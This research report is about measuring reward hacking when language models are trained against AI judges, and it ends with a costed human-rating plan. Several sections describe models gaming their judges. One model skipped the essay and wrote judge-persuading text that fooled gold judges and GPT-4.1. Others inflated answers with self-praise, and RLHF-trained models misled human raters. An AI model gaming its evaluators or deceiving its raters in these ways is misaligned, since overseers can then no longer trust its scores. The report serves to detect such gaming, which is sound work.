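Exploitation is most likely among the essays with the highest judge scores, so the developer can have experts rate those essays more often, as long as every essay has a known chance of selection above zero. If experts rated only the top-scoring essays, the developer would learn how far the judge overrates those but not how accurately it scores the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer weights each difference between the expert and judge scores by the inverse of that essay's chance of selection.

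Suppose the judge has scored 2,000 essays. Experts rate 100 of the 200 with the highest scores and 150 of the other 1,800, so an essay's chance of being rated is 1 in 2 in the first group and 1 in 12 in the second. On average, the experts rate the top essays 1.5 points below the judge's scores and the others 0.3 points below. Weighting these differences by each group's share of the essays gives a correction of 0.1 × (−1.5) + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.42 points. The plain average of all 250 differences is −0.78, which would overstate the judge's average error by nearly a factor of two.

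Expert ratings improve precision most in groups of essays where the judge's error varies most. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive a rule that samples these groups more heavily. High judge scores alone don't justify more ratings, because if the judge overrated every essay in the top group by exactly 1.5 points, a single expert rating would be enough to correct them all.

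The savings tend to be small. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 items have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is 200 effective ratings. The best split is 33 ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take 102. In Kim's comparisons, targeting saved at most 12.9%, when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

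Targeting the wrong group loses more precision than this. If the judge's error varies equally in both groups, the 250 ratings in the example with 2,000 essays are only as useful as 182 random ones. That split would be the most precise only if the error's SD were six times as large among the top essays as among the rest. A simple random sample is therefore the better default for measuring the gap. If the developer also wants to learn which tricks the model is using, experts can rate some extra high-scoring essays, and the estimate can include those ratings with appropriate weights.

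## When the reference judge or the raters are misled too: training against reasoning judges

A stronger AI judge can replace the experts only if it doesn't share the training judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the stronger judge was misled too.

### Fooling the gold judge

The gold judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which took the place of people, as in the synthetic experiments of Gao and colleagues. It scored about 164,000 answers to general prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score straight away. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote an analysis of the answer, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's analyses.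 The researchers then trained three small language models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the language models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Training against the non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

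With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, both sets of scores rose. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A gap test that used the gold judge as its reference would have shown little sign of a problem. But the researchers read about 100 outputs from one model trained this way, based on Llama 3.1, and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text designed to persuade a judge that its answer deserved a high score. When a prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the gold judge gave a 9 to an output that contained no essay.

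The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in training. That judge was GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far larger models from 2025. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. The models trained from the other two starting points didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against this kind of output, but the judge still gave it high scores.

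The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
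| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good training judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. The table also fits a less favorable explanation, that imitating the gold judge's reasoning may give a judge the same weaknesses, so that a trick that works on one works on the other. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

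A few human ratings would have exposed these outputs, because anyone can see that an essay is missing, but a bias that human raters share with the judge is much harder to find.

### Why more ratings don't remove shared bias

The reference's scores contain bias as well as noise, like the judge's scores in Wang and colleagues' model. Extra ratings average out the noise but leave the bias unchanged. The gap test subtracts one score from the other, so any inflation the two share cancels out and looks like a real improvement.

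Let *s* be the share of the judge's inflation that also appears in the reference's scores. If the true gap is *g*, the observed gap is (1 − *s*) × *g*, so the number of ratings needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)². This factor is 4 when *s* is 0.5 and 25 when *s* is 0.8. The table uses the standard assumptions of one rater per essay and 80% power, and gives gaps in rating SDs.

| Share absorbed (*s*) | Essays per checkpoint, true gap of 0.5 | Essays per checkpoint, true gap of 0.2 |
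| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63 | 393 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 698 |
| 0.5 | 252 | 1,570 |
| 0.8 | 1,570 | 9,813 |
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When the reference is misled too, more ratings can make a tolerance test more likely to wrongly clear a run. Suppose the true gap is 0.5, the reference misses half of it, and the developer wants to show that the gap is below 0.4. With 63 essays per checkpoint, the study would wrongly clear the run about 13% of the time. With 698, it would do so 80% of the time, because the confidence interval narrows around 0.25 instead of 0.5. With an unbiased reference, the study would clear the run less than 1% of the time at either sample size.

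Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give an example using mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answers. Their judge assessed each solution eight times, and the model's reward was the average verdict. The model still learned to exploit the judge, whose verdicts became less accurate as training went on. Giving the judge new information helped. When the model also had to play a critic who argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the highest accuracy on new problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. This worked only with a limit of up to 150 words on the critic's argument. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments.

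A developer can't estimate *s* from the judge's scores and the reference's ratings alone, because shared inflation and real improvement have the same effect on both. Defining human quality as the experts' average rating has the same problem, because a trick that fools nearly all the experts raises human quality by that definition even though the essays haven't improved.

### Panels of AI judges

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using AI judges as a reference. Paying experts to rate 393 essays from each of 20 checkpoints would cost about $33,000 at the essay-editing study's wages. AI judges cost far less, and a developer can rerun them on old checkpoints. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of ways to reduce hacking, checks the model every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. It treats that judge's scores as the best available estimate of quality,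 not as the truth.

Using several model families should reduce the chance that the reference shares the training judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge from the previous experiment, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Because the researchers counted only unanimous rejections, these figures probably understate the share of criteria wrongly marked as met.

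An outside benchmark supports the panel's conclusion. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The panel members also agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

Yet the same study gives reasons to expect shared bias. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly identical. Both often gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion. If these errors are typical of models that check rubrics, the panel may make some of them too, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule this out.

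The rubric was another source of bias. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Human experts who mark essays strictly by the judge's rubric could make the same mistake.

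Adding more judges brings little extra information. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* compared 32 models' answers with people's on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Based on how often the models made the same errors, the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The panel's votes matched the spread of human answers as well as those of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people per question. Adding similar judges without limit would raise that only to 2.4 to 4.0 people.

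The reason is that the judges' errors are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, the error variance of *m* judges, relative to that of one, is

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ρ

The study's figures imply a ρ of about 0.42 for one of the tasks. At that value, averaging three judges leaves 61% of a single judge's error variance, averaging 32 leaves 44%, and averaging an unlimited number leaves 42%. These figures are too optimistic for a training run, because the formula covers only errors that vary from one item to another. If every judge overrates all the essays from late in training by half a point, their average will also be half a point too high.

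It makes more sense to choose judges that make different errors. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but less similar ones raised the study's measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

A panel is therefore useful for tracking a run and choosing which checkpoints the experts should read. Bias shared with the training judge tends to hide gaps, so the developer should take any gap the panel finds seriously, and still needs human raters when it finds none.

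### How training can mislead people

People can be biased in the same direction as the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on tasks with known answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a model against a reward model. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

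| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, but approval rose by at least 0.12 to 0.29 SDs (a yes-or-no verdict has an SD of at most 50 percentage points). If essay raters are as easy to mislead, their bias could be as large as the 0.2 SD gap that the earlier designs try to detect. The raters didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

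Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human part of the study.

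This weakens the claim about standard training, but not the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers they saw. It may also matter less for essays. In question answering, failing to show the reward model the passage is an avoidable mistake, but an essay judge normally can't check whether an anecdote happened or a statistic is real. In the essay-editing study, the judge gave full marks to an essay about an invented friend. Human raters have the same difficulty. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) asked readers to compare an AI-written text with a human-written one. Those who thought the AI text was at least as good had mistaken its fabricated evidence for real research data.

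Other evidence suggests that human errors don't simply average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets were skewed in a particular direction. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps.

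### Expertise, time and separate items

Expert readers notice things that others miss. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), AI models imitated well-known authors from examples in a prompt. Trained writers preferred the human-written version in 82.7% of comparisons, and lay readers in 44%. When a model was instead fine-tuned on an author's work, both groups preferred the AI version, and the difference between them shrank to 6.7 points. The fine-tuned writing may have been better, but the study also suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to recognise AI text. If so, their advantage depended partly on knowing what to look for, and a model trained against a judge may develop faults that no expert has seen before.

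More time should help if raters can use it to check claims. Reading an essay for longer won't reveal whether a study it cites exists, but looking the study up probably will. The correct answers in the question task came from people who had the passage and no time limit, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their own raters would have done better with more than three minutes.

A developer could ask experts to spend half an hour checking each essay in a random subset, then compare their ratings with ordinary ratings of the same essays. For 100 essays from each of two checkpoints, the checking would cost $2,500. If both kinds of rating are equally noisy, with a reliability of 0.5, the comparison could detect shared inflation of about 0.4 rating SDs. Detecting smaller inflation would take more essays.

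Separate rubric items can show where the judge and the raters disagree, as they did in the essay-editing study, but they don't protect against faults the rubric leaves out, as the medical answers show. A better rating form would include items for faults the judge is likely to miss, such as invented evidence, and an overall score that raters can give without following the rubric. Wen and colleagues, who asked only whether each output was correct, suggest testing whether more detailed feedback is harder to exploit.

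### Self-praise and stress tests

Some signs of exploitation are visible without ratings. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model on mainly Chinese writing tasks, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a judge that writes a critique of two texts and compares them. They measured the length of the responses and of any passages in which the model explained how well it had met the request.

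| | Ordinary reward model | Comparing judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length of response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-praise | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score from a model of human preferences | 2.83 | 3.84 |

Self-praise accounts for about 62% of the difference in length. The version trained with the ordinary reward model also began to produce largely unreadable text, yet it got the highest WritingBench score in the comparison. A developer who used WritingBench as the reference would have concluded that this version wrote better.

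Jia and colleagues asked people to compare texts on 166 tasks. The model trained with the comparing judge won 28 comparisons against its counterpart, lost 18 and tied 120, which isn't a significant difference. But these models had a different starting point from the version that had gone wrong, so the study doesn't show how human raters would have reacted to the self-praise.

Length alone doesn't prove exploitation, because a longer essay can be a better one. A more direct test is to remove the suspicious feature and score the essay again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed a systematic version. The Evaluator Stress Test makes five copies of an output with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes five more with the same formatting but paraphrased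 or condensed content. The judge scores them all, and the test calculates

format share = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

Each effect is the average drop in score from the original to the altered copies. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A share above about 0.6 suggests the score depends more on presentation than content.

The researchers combined this test with two others and tried the full system on 1,200 human-annotated outputs. It caught 78.6% of the outputs that exploited the judge, and 74.2% of its warnings were correct. The warnings typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. But the share of correct warnings depends on how common exploitation is, and about 17% of the 1,200 outputs were exploitative. If only 2% were exploitative early in a run, roughly four in five warnings would be false at the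 reported false positive rate of 6.2%. A developer should therefore look for a rise in the number of warnings rather than rely on any single one.

The stress test is also weak against tricks that survive reformatting, catching only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. Another part of the system, which tracks the correlation between judge and human scores, caught 67% to 71% of them. But it works only if the human scores reflect the fault, and essay raters may not recognise an invented citation.

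Even so, unlike ratings, the stress test doesn't need a trustworthy reference. Both versions of an essay have the same content, so the developer knows their scores should be similar. The test also never subtracts the raters' scores from the judge's, so a bias they share can't cancel out.

A developer can apply the same method to the raters. Suppose that removing self-praise lowers the judge's converted score by 0.6 rating SDs. Some experts rate the original essays and others rate the versions without self-praise, whose mean rating is 0.2 lower. Self-praise then raises the experts' ratings by a third as much as it raises the judge's score, so *s* is one third, and an observed gap of 0.4 from this feature corresponds to a true gap of 0.6. At a reliability of 0.5, detecting the experts' shift of 0.2 takes 197 essays with one rating of each version, or 394 ratings. This is about half as many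 as the gap test needs, because comparing two versions of the same essay cancels out the essay's quality. The estimate of *s* applies only to self-praise, and the developer has to suspect a feature before testing it.

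## A complete rating plan for one training run

In this hypothetical example, a developer trains a model to write essays that a judge scores highly, and saves the starting model and six later checkpoints, evenly spaced in the square root of the KL distance. Each essay gets one expert rating, with a reliability of 0.5. Every expert reads the same mix of checkpoints, shuffled and unlabelled, so differences in the experts' severity cancel out. The developer will tolerate a gap of less than 0.3 rating SDs and wants 80% power to detect a gap of 0.3 SDs. If the rating SD is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, that gap is 0.45 points.

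### Six chances of a false alarm

If none of the six checkpoints has a gap and the developer tests each at the 5% level, independent tests would give at least one false alarm 26% of the time. These tests aren't independent, because all six use the same starting essays, and an unusual batch distorts all the comparisons together. This lowers the figure to about 21%, which is still about four times the intended rate.

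The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by six, giving each test a false alarm rate of 0.83%. An estimate must then be at least 2.638 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.960, to count as significant. Adding the 0.842 for 80% power and squaring gives 12.1, which replaces 7.85 in the sample-size formula. The developer therefore needs 54% more ratings.

This correction is slightly too strict because it ignores the overlap between the tests. For many correlated tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates the overlap from the data. Accounting for the overlap exactly would lower the factor here only to about 11.6, so dividing by six is good enough for planning.

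The developer can divide the 5% error rate unequally among the tests, as long as they set the split in advance. This is called alpha spending. Since the gap usually grows during a run, it could make sense to allot 0.5% to each of the first five checkpoints and 2.5% to the last. The last comparison would then take 212 essays per checkpoint instead of 270, while each earlier one would take 296.

Alpha spending also lets a developer test one checkpoint before all its ratings are in. Testing at 5% halfway through and again at the end would raise the false alarm rate to 8.3%. A standard plan, called O'Brien-Fleming, tests at about 0.5% halfway and 4.8% at the end, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. It adds less than 1% to the maximum number of ratings. The study will stop halfway about 20% of the time if the gap is the size the developer planned for, and 88% of the time if it is twice that size.

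### Stopping at any moment

Unlike alpha spending, a confidence sequence doesn't require a schedule or even a spending rule. It is a series of intervals, updated after each rating, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the mean. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as the ratings come in. Bets against the true value are fair, so that gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value whose gambler hasn't yet reached $20.

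*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) combines this idea with a method for choosing which items people should label. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied synthetic judges.) The method learns from earlier labels how uncertain the human label is for each new item, given several AI judges' scores. It requests human labels more often where that uncertainty is high, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

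They tested it on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the human voter. It needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. In a simulation, choosing items this way took about 10% fewer labels than choosing them at random. Choosing the items on which the AI judges disagreed most was markedly worse than random choice, though it might seem a natural way to pick essays for experts.

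Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. The agreement rate was about 62%, so a plain random sample of 362 comparisons, analysed once, would give an interval of the same width without AI judges. In the simulation, the method's interval was 0.034 wide when calculated once at the end, but the confidence sequence was 0.054 wide. Narrowing the sequence to 0.034 would take about 2.5 times as many labels, so a developer with six scheduled tests is better off collecting the extra 54% of labels.

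The method also assumes the items come from an unchanging population. That is true of one checkpoint, because a saved model doesn't change and the developer can draw prompts at random, but not of a whole training run. If the gap were zero at the first three checkpoints and 0.6 at the last three, a sequence that pooled them equally would settle around 0.3, which isn't the gap at any checkpoint. So each checkpoint needs its own sequence and its own share of the 5%.

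Gao and colleagues also list noise-free labels as an assumption. Random noise in essay ratings would mostly widen the interval. Experts' tastes in style are a bigger problem, as they were in the earlier designs.

### From 1,890 ratings to 1,280

In the simplest design, each checkpoint's essays answer different prompts, so *V* is 2. The formula gives 12.1 × 2 / 0.09, or 270 essays per checkpoint after rounding up. For seven checkpoints, that is 1,890 ratings.

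Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the number of essays needed. If half of the essay variance of 0.5 comes from the prompt, *V* falls to 1.5, as in the earlier paired example, and each checkpoint needs only 202 essays, or 1,414 ratings in total.

Judge scores can reduce the required number of ratings further, by the savings formula for two-stage sampling. Among essays on the same prompt, a single rating has a variance of 0.25 from the essay and 0.5 from noise. A judge can't predict the noise, so even a perfect one could explain only a third of the variance in the paired differences. That would lower *V* to 1.0, which gives the lowest possible requirement of 135 essays per checkpoint, or 945 ratings.

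A more realistic figure is 20%, although even this requires a good judge, whose scores correlate at 0.77 with human ratings of quality among essays on the same prompt. The plan then requires 162 essays per checkpoint, or 1,134 ratings.

The developer can also save ratings by rating more essays from the starting model than from each later checkpoint, because a rating of a starting essay improves all six comparisons and a rating of a later essay improves only one. If the starting model gets *a* ratings and each later checkpoint gets *b*, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/*a* + 1/*b*, and the total number of ratings is *a* + 6*b*. For a given variance, the total is smallest when *a* is √6, or about 2.45, times *b*. The total is then proportional to (1 + √6)² = 11.9, compared with 14 for equal numbers, a saving of 15%. In the simplest design, 462 starting essays and 190 from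 each later checkpoint, a total of 1,602 ratings, would give about the same precision as 270 from each.

When the prompts are shared, the starting model can write several essays on each. With three starting essays per prompt and one from each later checkpoint, 108 prompts are enough, for a total of 972 ratings.

These figures leave out the error in the regression slope. If the judge's score has risen by one SD, measured among essays on the same prompt, that error adds substantially to the variance of the gap. It also makes starting essays more useful, so the best whole number of them per prompt rises to four. The final plan has 128 prompts with ten essays each.

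| Design | Starting essays | Essays per later checkpoint | Total ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 270 | 270 | 1,890 |
| Same prompts | 202 | 202 | 1,414 |
| Judge scores predict 20% of the variance | 162 | 162 | 1,134 |
| Three starting essays per prompt | 324 | 108 | 972 |
| Four per prompt, allowing for error in the slope | 512 | 128 | 1,280 |

If the judge's score has instead risen by two SDs, the smallest gap this plan can detect with 80% power is 0.38. If the judge predicts only 7% of the variance, as in Landesberg's analysis of chatbot answers to the same prompt, the plan needs 149 prompts and 1,490 ratings.

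Thirty-two experts could each take four prompts and read all ten essays on each prompt, so that every expert rates the same mix of checkpoints. The plan works best if the experts read everything after the run. If the developer instead sends out essays in batches during the run, to be able to stop it early, the first tests will have less power because they will have fewer ratings of essays from the start of the run.

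### A pilot for the variances

The variances in this case are assumptions, and a real developer should estimate them first. A pilot could use 50 prompts, with two starting essays per prompt and two experts per essay, or 200 ratings in total. The second rating of each essay lets the developer estimate the noise, and the second essay on each prompt shows how much quality varies within prompts. The developer can also calculate how much of the variance the judge predicts.

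The plan depends mainly on the variance of single ratings within a prompt, which is 0.75 here. The pilot's estimate of this variance would have a standard error of about 0.11, or 14%. Increasing the planned number of prompts by 12%, from 128 to 144, would give roughly an 80% chance of having enough.

The first batch of later essays will show whether the variance has changed during training. The developer can check this without calculating the gap, so it doesn't count as another look at the result.

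### Money and hours

Published pay for rating a text varies almost fourfold. For *HoWToBench*, Feng and colleagues paid annotators $10 for nine texts, or $1.11 each. The two tutors in *iRULER* earned $70.50 for 60 short essays, about $1.18 each, and finished within a day. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with a master's degree or PhD received $15 for five essays, or $3.00 each, plus a chance to win $10. *From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (2026), which analyses the costs of automated essay scoring, also uses a price of $3.00 per human-scored response. At the $25 an hour that Pan and colleagues paid, a ten-minute rating costs $4.17.

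The 1,280 ratings would cost about $1,420 at the lowest rate, $3,840 at $3.00 each and $5,330 at the highest rate. The low rates may not pay for careful reading. At $25 an hour, $1.18 covers less than three minutes, although wages differ between countries. The graders who earned $3.00 per essay were told to check factual claims against outside sources if necessary, which matters if the model invents evidence.

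At ten minutes per essay, the experts would need 213 hours in total, or just under seven hours each. *SRS-Stories* (2025) allowed its crowdworkers only about four minutes per short story. At that speed, the total would be 87 hours. The study also included a story deliberately spoiled with shuffled paragraphs and obvious grammatical errors, and rejected anyone who rated it above the middle of the scale. Adding one such essay per expert would add only 32 ratings to the plan.

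The price per rating leaves out other costs. An hour of paid training for each expert would add $800, and the pilot about $830. At the highest rate, the whole study would cost roughly $7,000.

### A simulation recipe

A simulation can include the experts' differing tastes in style, which the formula leaves out. The variances below are in squared rating SDs.

```
choose a human gain and a judge gain for each later checkpoint
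repeat 10,000 times:
    for each of 32 experts:
        draw a severity, and a taste for each of the 7 checkpoints
    for each of 128 prompts:
        draw a prompt effect (variance 0.25) and assign an expert
        for each of 10 essays (4 starting, 1 per later checkpoint):
            quality = prompt effect + essay effect (variance 0.25)
            rating  = quality + human gain + severity + taste
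                      + noise (variance 0.50)
            judge   = quality + judge gain + error (variance 0.17)
    slope = regression of rating on judge within prompts,
            using starting essays only
    for each later checkpoint:
        gap = slope × change in mean judge score
              − change in mean rating
        standard error = jackknife: redo the slope and the gap
                         without each expert in turn
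        record the outcome under the decision rule
report how often each outcome occurred
```

The gains are zero for the starting model. A judge gain of 0.65 and a human gain of 0.09 produce a gap of 0.3, because the slope is about 0.6. With no variation in taste, the simulation should detect that gap a little under 80% of the time. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code.

The developer can then account for variation in the experts' tastes. If their tastes in checkpoints vary as much as the AP Chinese raters' tastes in students did (a variance of 0.12 on this scale), the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of about 0.42, up from 0.30. With 64 experts reading two prompts each, the gap would be 0.37. No published study seems to have measured how much experts' tastes vary between checkpoints of one model.

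### Three possible outcomes

The plan gives each estimated gap a standard error of about 0.086. The developer can sort the checkpoints by a rule written down before anyone rates an essay:

- **Gap shown:** the interval corrected for six tests lies entirely above zero. The estimated gap must exceed about 0.23.
- **Gap below tolerance shown:** the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval is below 0.3. The estimate must be below about 0.13.
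- **Undecided:** anything in between.

| True gap | Gap shown | Gap below tolerance shown | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 19% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

The second outcome needs no correction for six tests if the developer clears the run only when every checkpoint passes, because extra checkpoints then make a mistaken clearance less likely. If even one checkpoint has a gap of 0.3, the chance of clearing the whole run is at most 2.5%. With 270 essays per checkpoint and no true gaps, the developer would clear the run about 77% of the time. Using the corrected intervals would lower that to 48%. A developer who wants to clear individual checkpoints in order to release one of them does need the correction.

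If the ratings show a gap, someone should read the essays to find out what the model is exploiting before training continues. If the result is undecided, the developer can collect more ratings, but the plan must set aside part of the error rate for this additional look at the data. A much larger study could show that a gap exists but is below 0.3, in which case the developer should report both findings.

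### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the simplest design with 1,890 ratings.

| Change | Total ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Tolerated gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 4,242 |
| Tolerated gap of 0.5 | 679 |
| 90% power | 2,394 |
| Reliability of 0.75 | 1,890 |
| Three later checkpoints instead of six | 932 |
| Last checkpoint only | 350 |

For a developer who needs all six checkpoints, the tolerated gap affects the number of ratings most. A tolerance of 0.15 would take about 7,500 ratings. The number of checkpoints matters almost as much. Rating only the last checkpoint cuts the total by 81%, partly because there are fewer essays to read and partly because a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Rating every checkpoint is worthwhile mainly when the developer wants to know when the gap appeared or which checkpoint to keep.

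### What 200 ratings can show

A team that can collect only 200 ratings should skip the checkpoints in the middle of the run. Splitting the ratings across all seven checkpoints would leave about 28 essays from each, and the minimum detectable gap would be about 0.8 rating SDs even if the checkpoints shared the same prompts.

With 50 prompts and two essays per prompt from each end of the run, the team could detect a change in human quality of 0.34. If the conversion were exact and the judge predicted 20% of the variance, the minimum detectable gap would be 0.31. Estimating the slope from the same 100 starting essays raises that minimum to 0.43 when the judge's score has risen by one SD. The study would then usually detect severe exploitation, finding a gap of 0.6 about 97% of the time, but it could miss a gap of 0.3.

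The analysis would compare the two ends of the training run on 50 prompts. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 items. In simulations, most kinds of bootstrap interval were too narrow.

The experts can also note any faults they find. If none of the 100 late essays has a particular fault, it probably affects fewer than 3% of the model's essays, provided the experts would recognise it. A trick that appears in a third of the essays would be obvious long before a test of averages became significant.

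### One run and other seeds

All these ratings describe a single training run. If the developer trained the model again with a different random seed, the model might learn to exploit a different weakness in the judge, or the same one later in training. Rating more essays from the first run can't show how much the gap varies between runs.

Suppose the true gap at the last checkpoint varies between seeds with an SD of 0.2. Even if the developer measured the gap perfectly in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would typically extend about 0.5 in each direction. To support a claim about the training method, it is better to rate only the first and last checkpoints of several runs. At 350 ratings per run, five runs would take 1,750 ratings, slightly fewer than the simplest design for one run. The interval would then extend about 0.28 in each direction.
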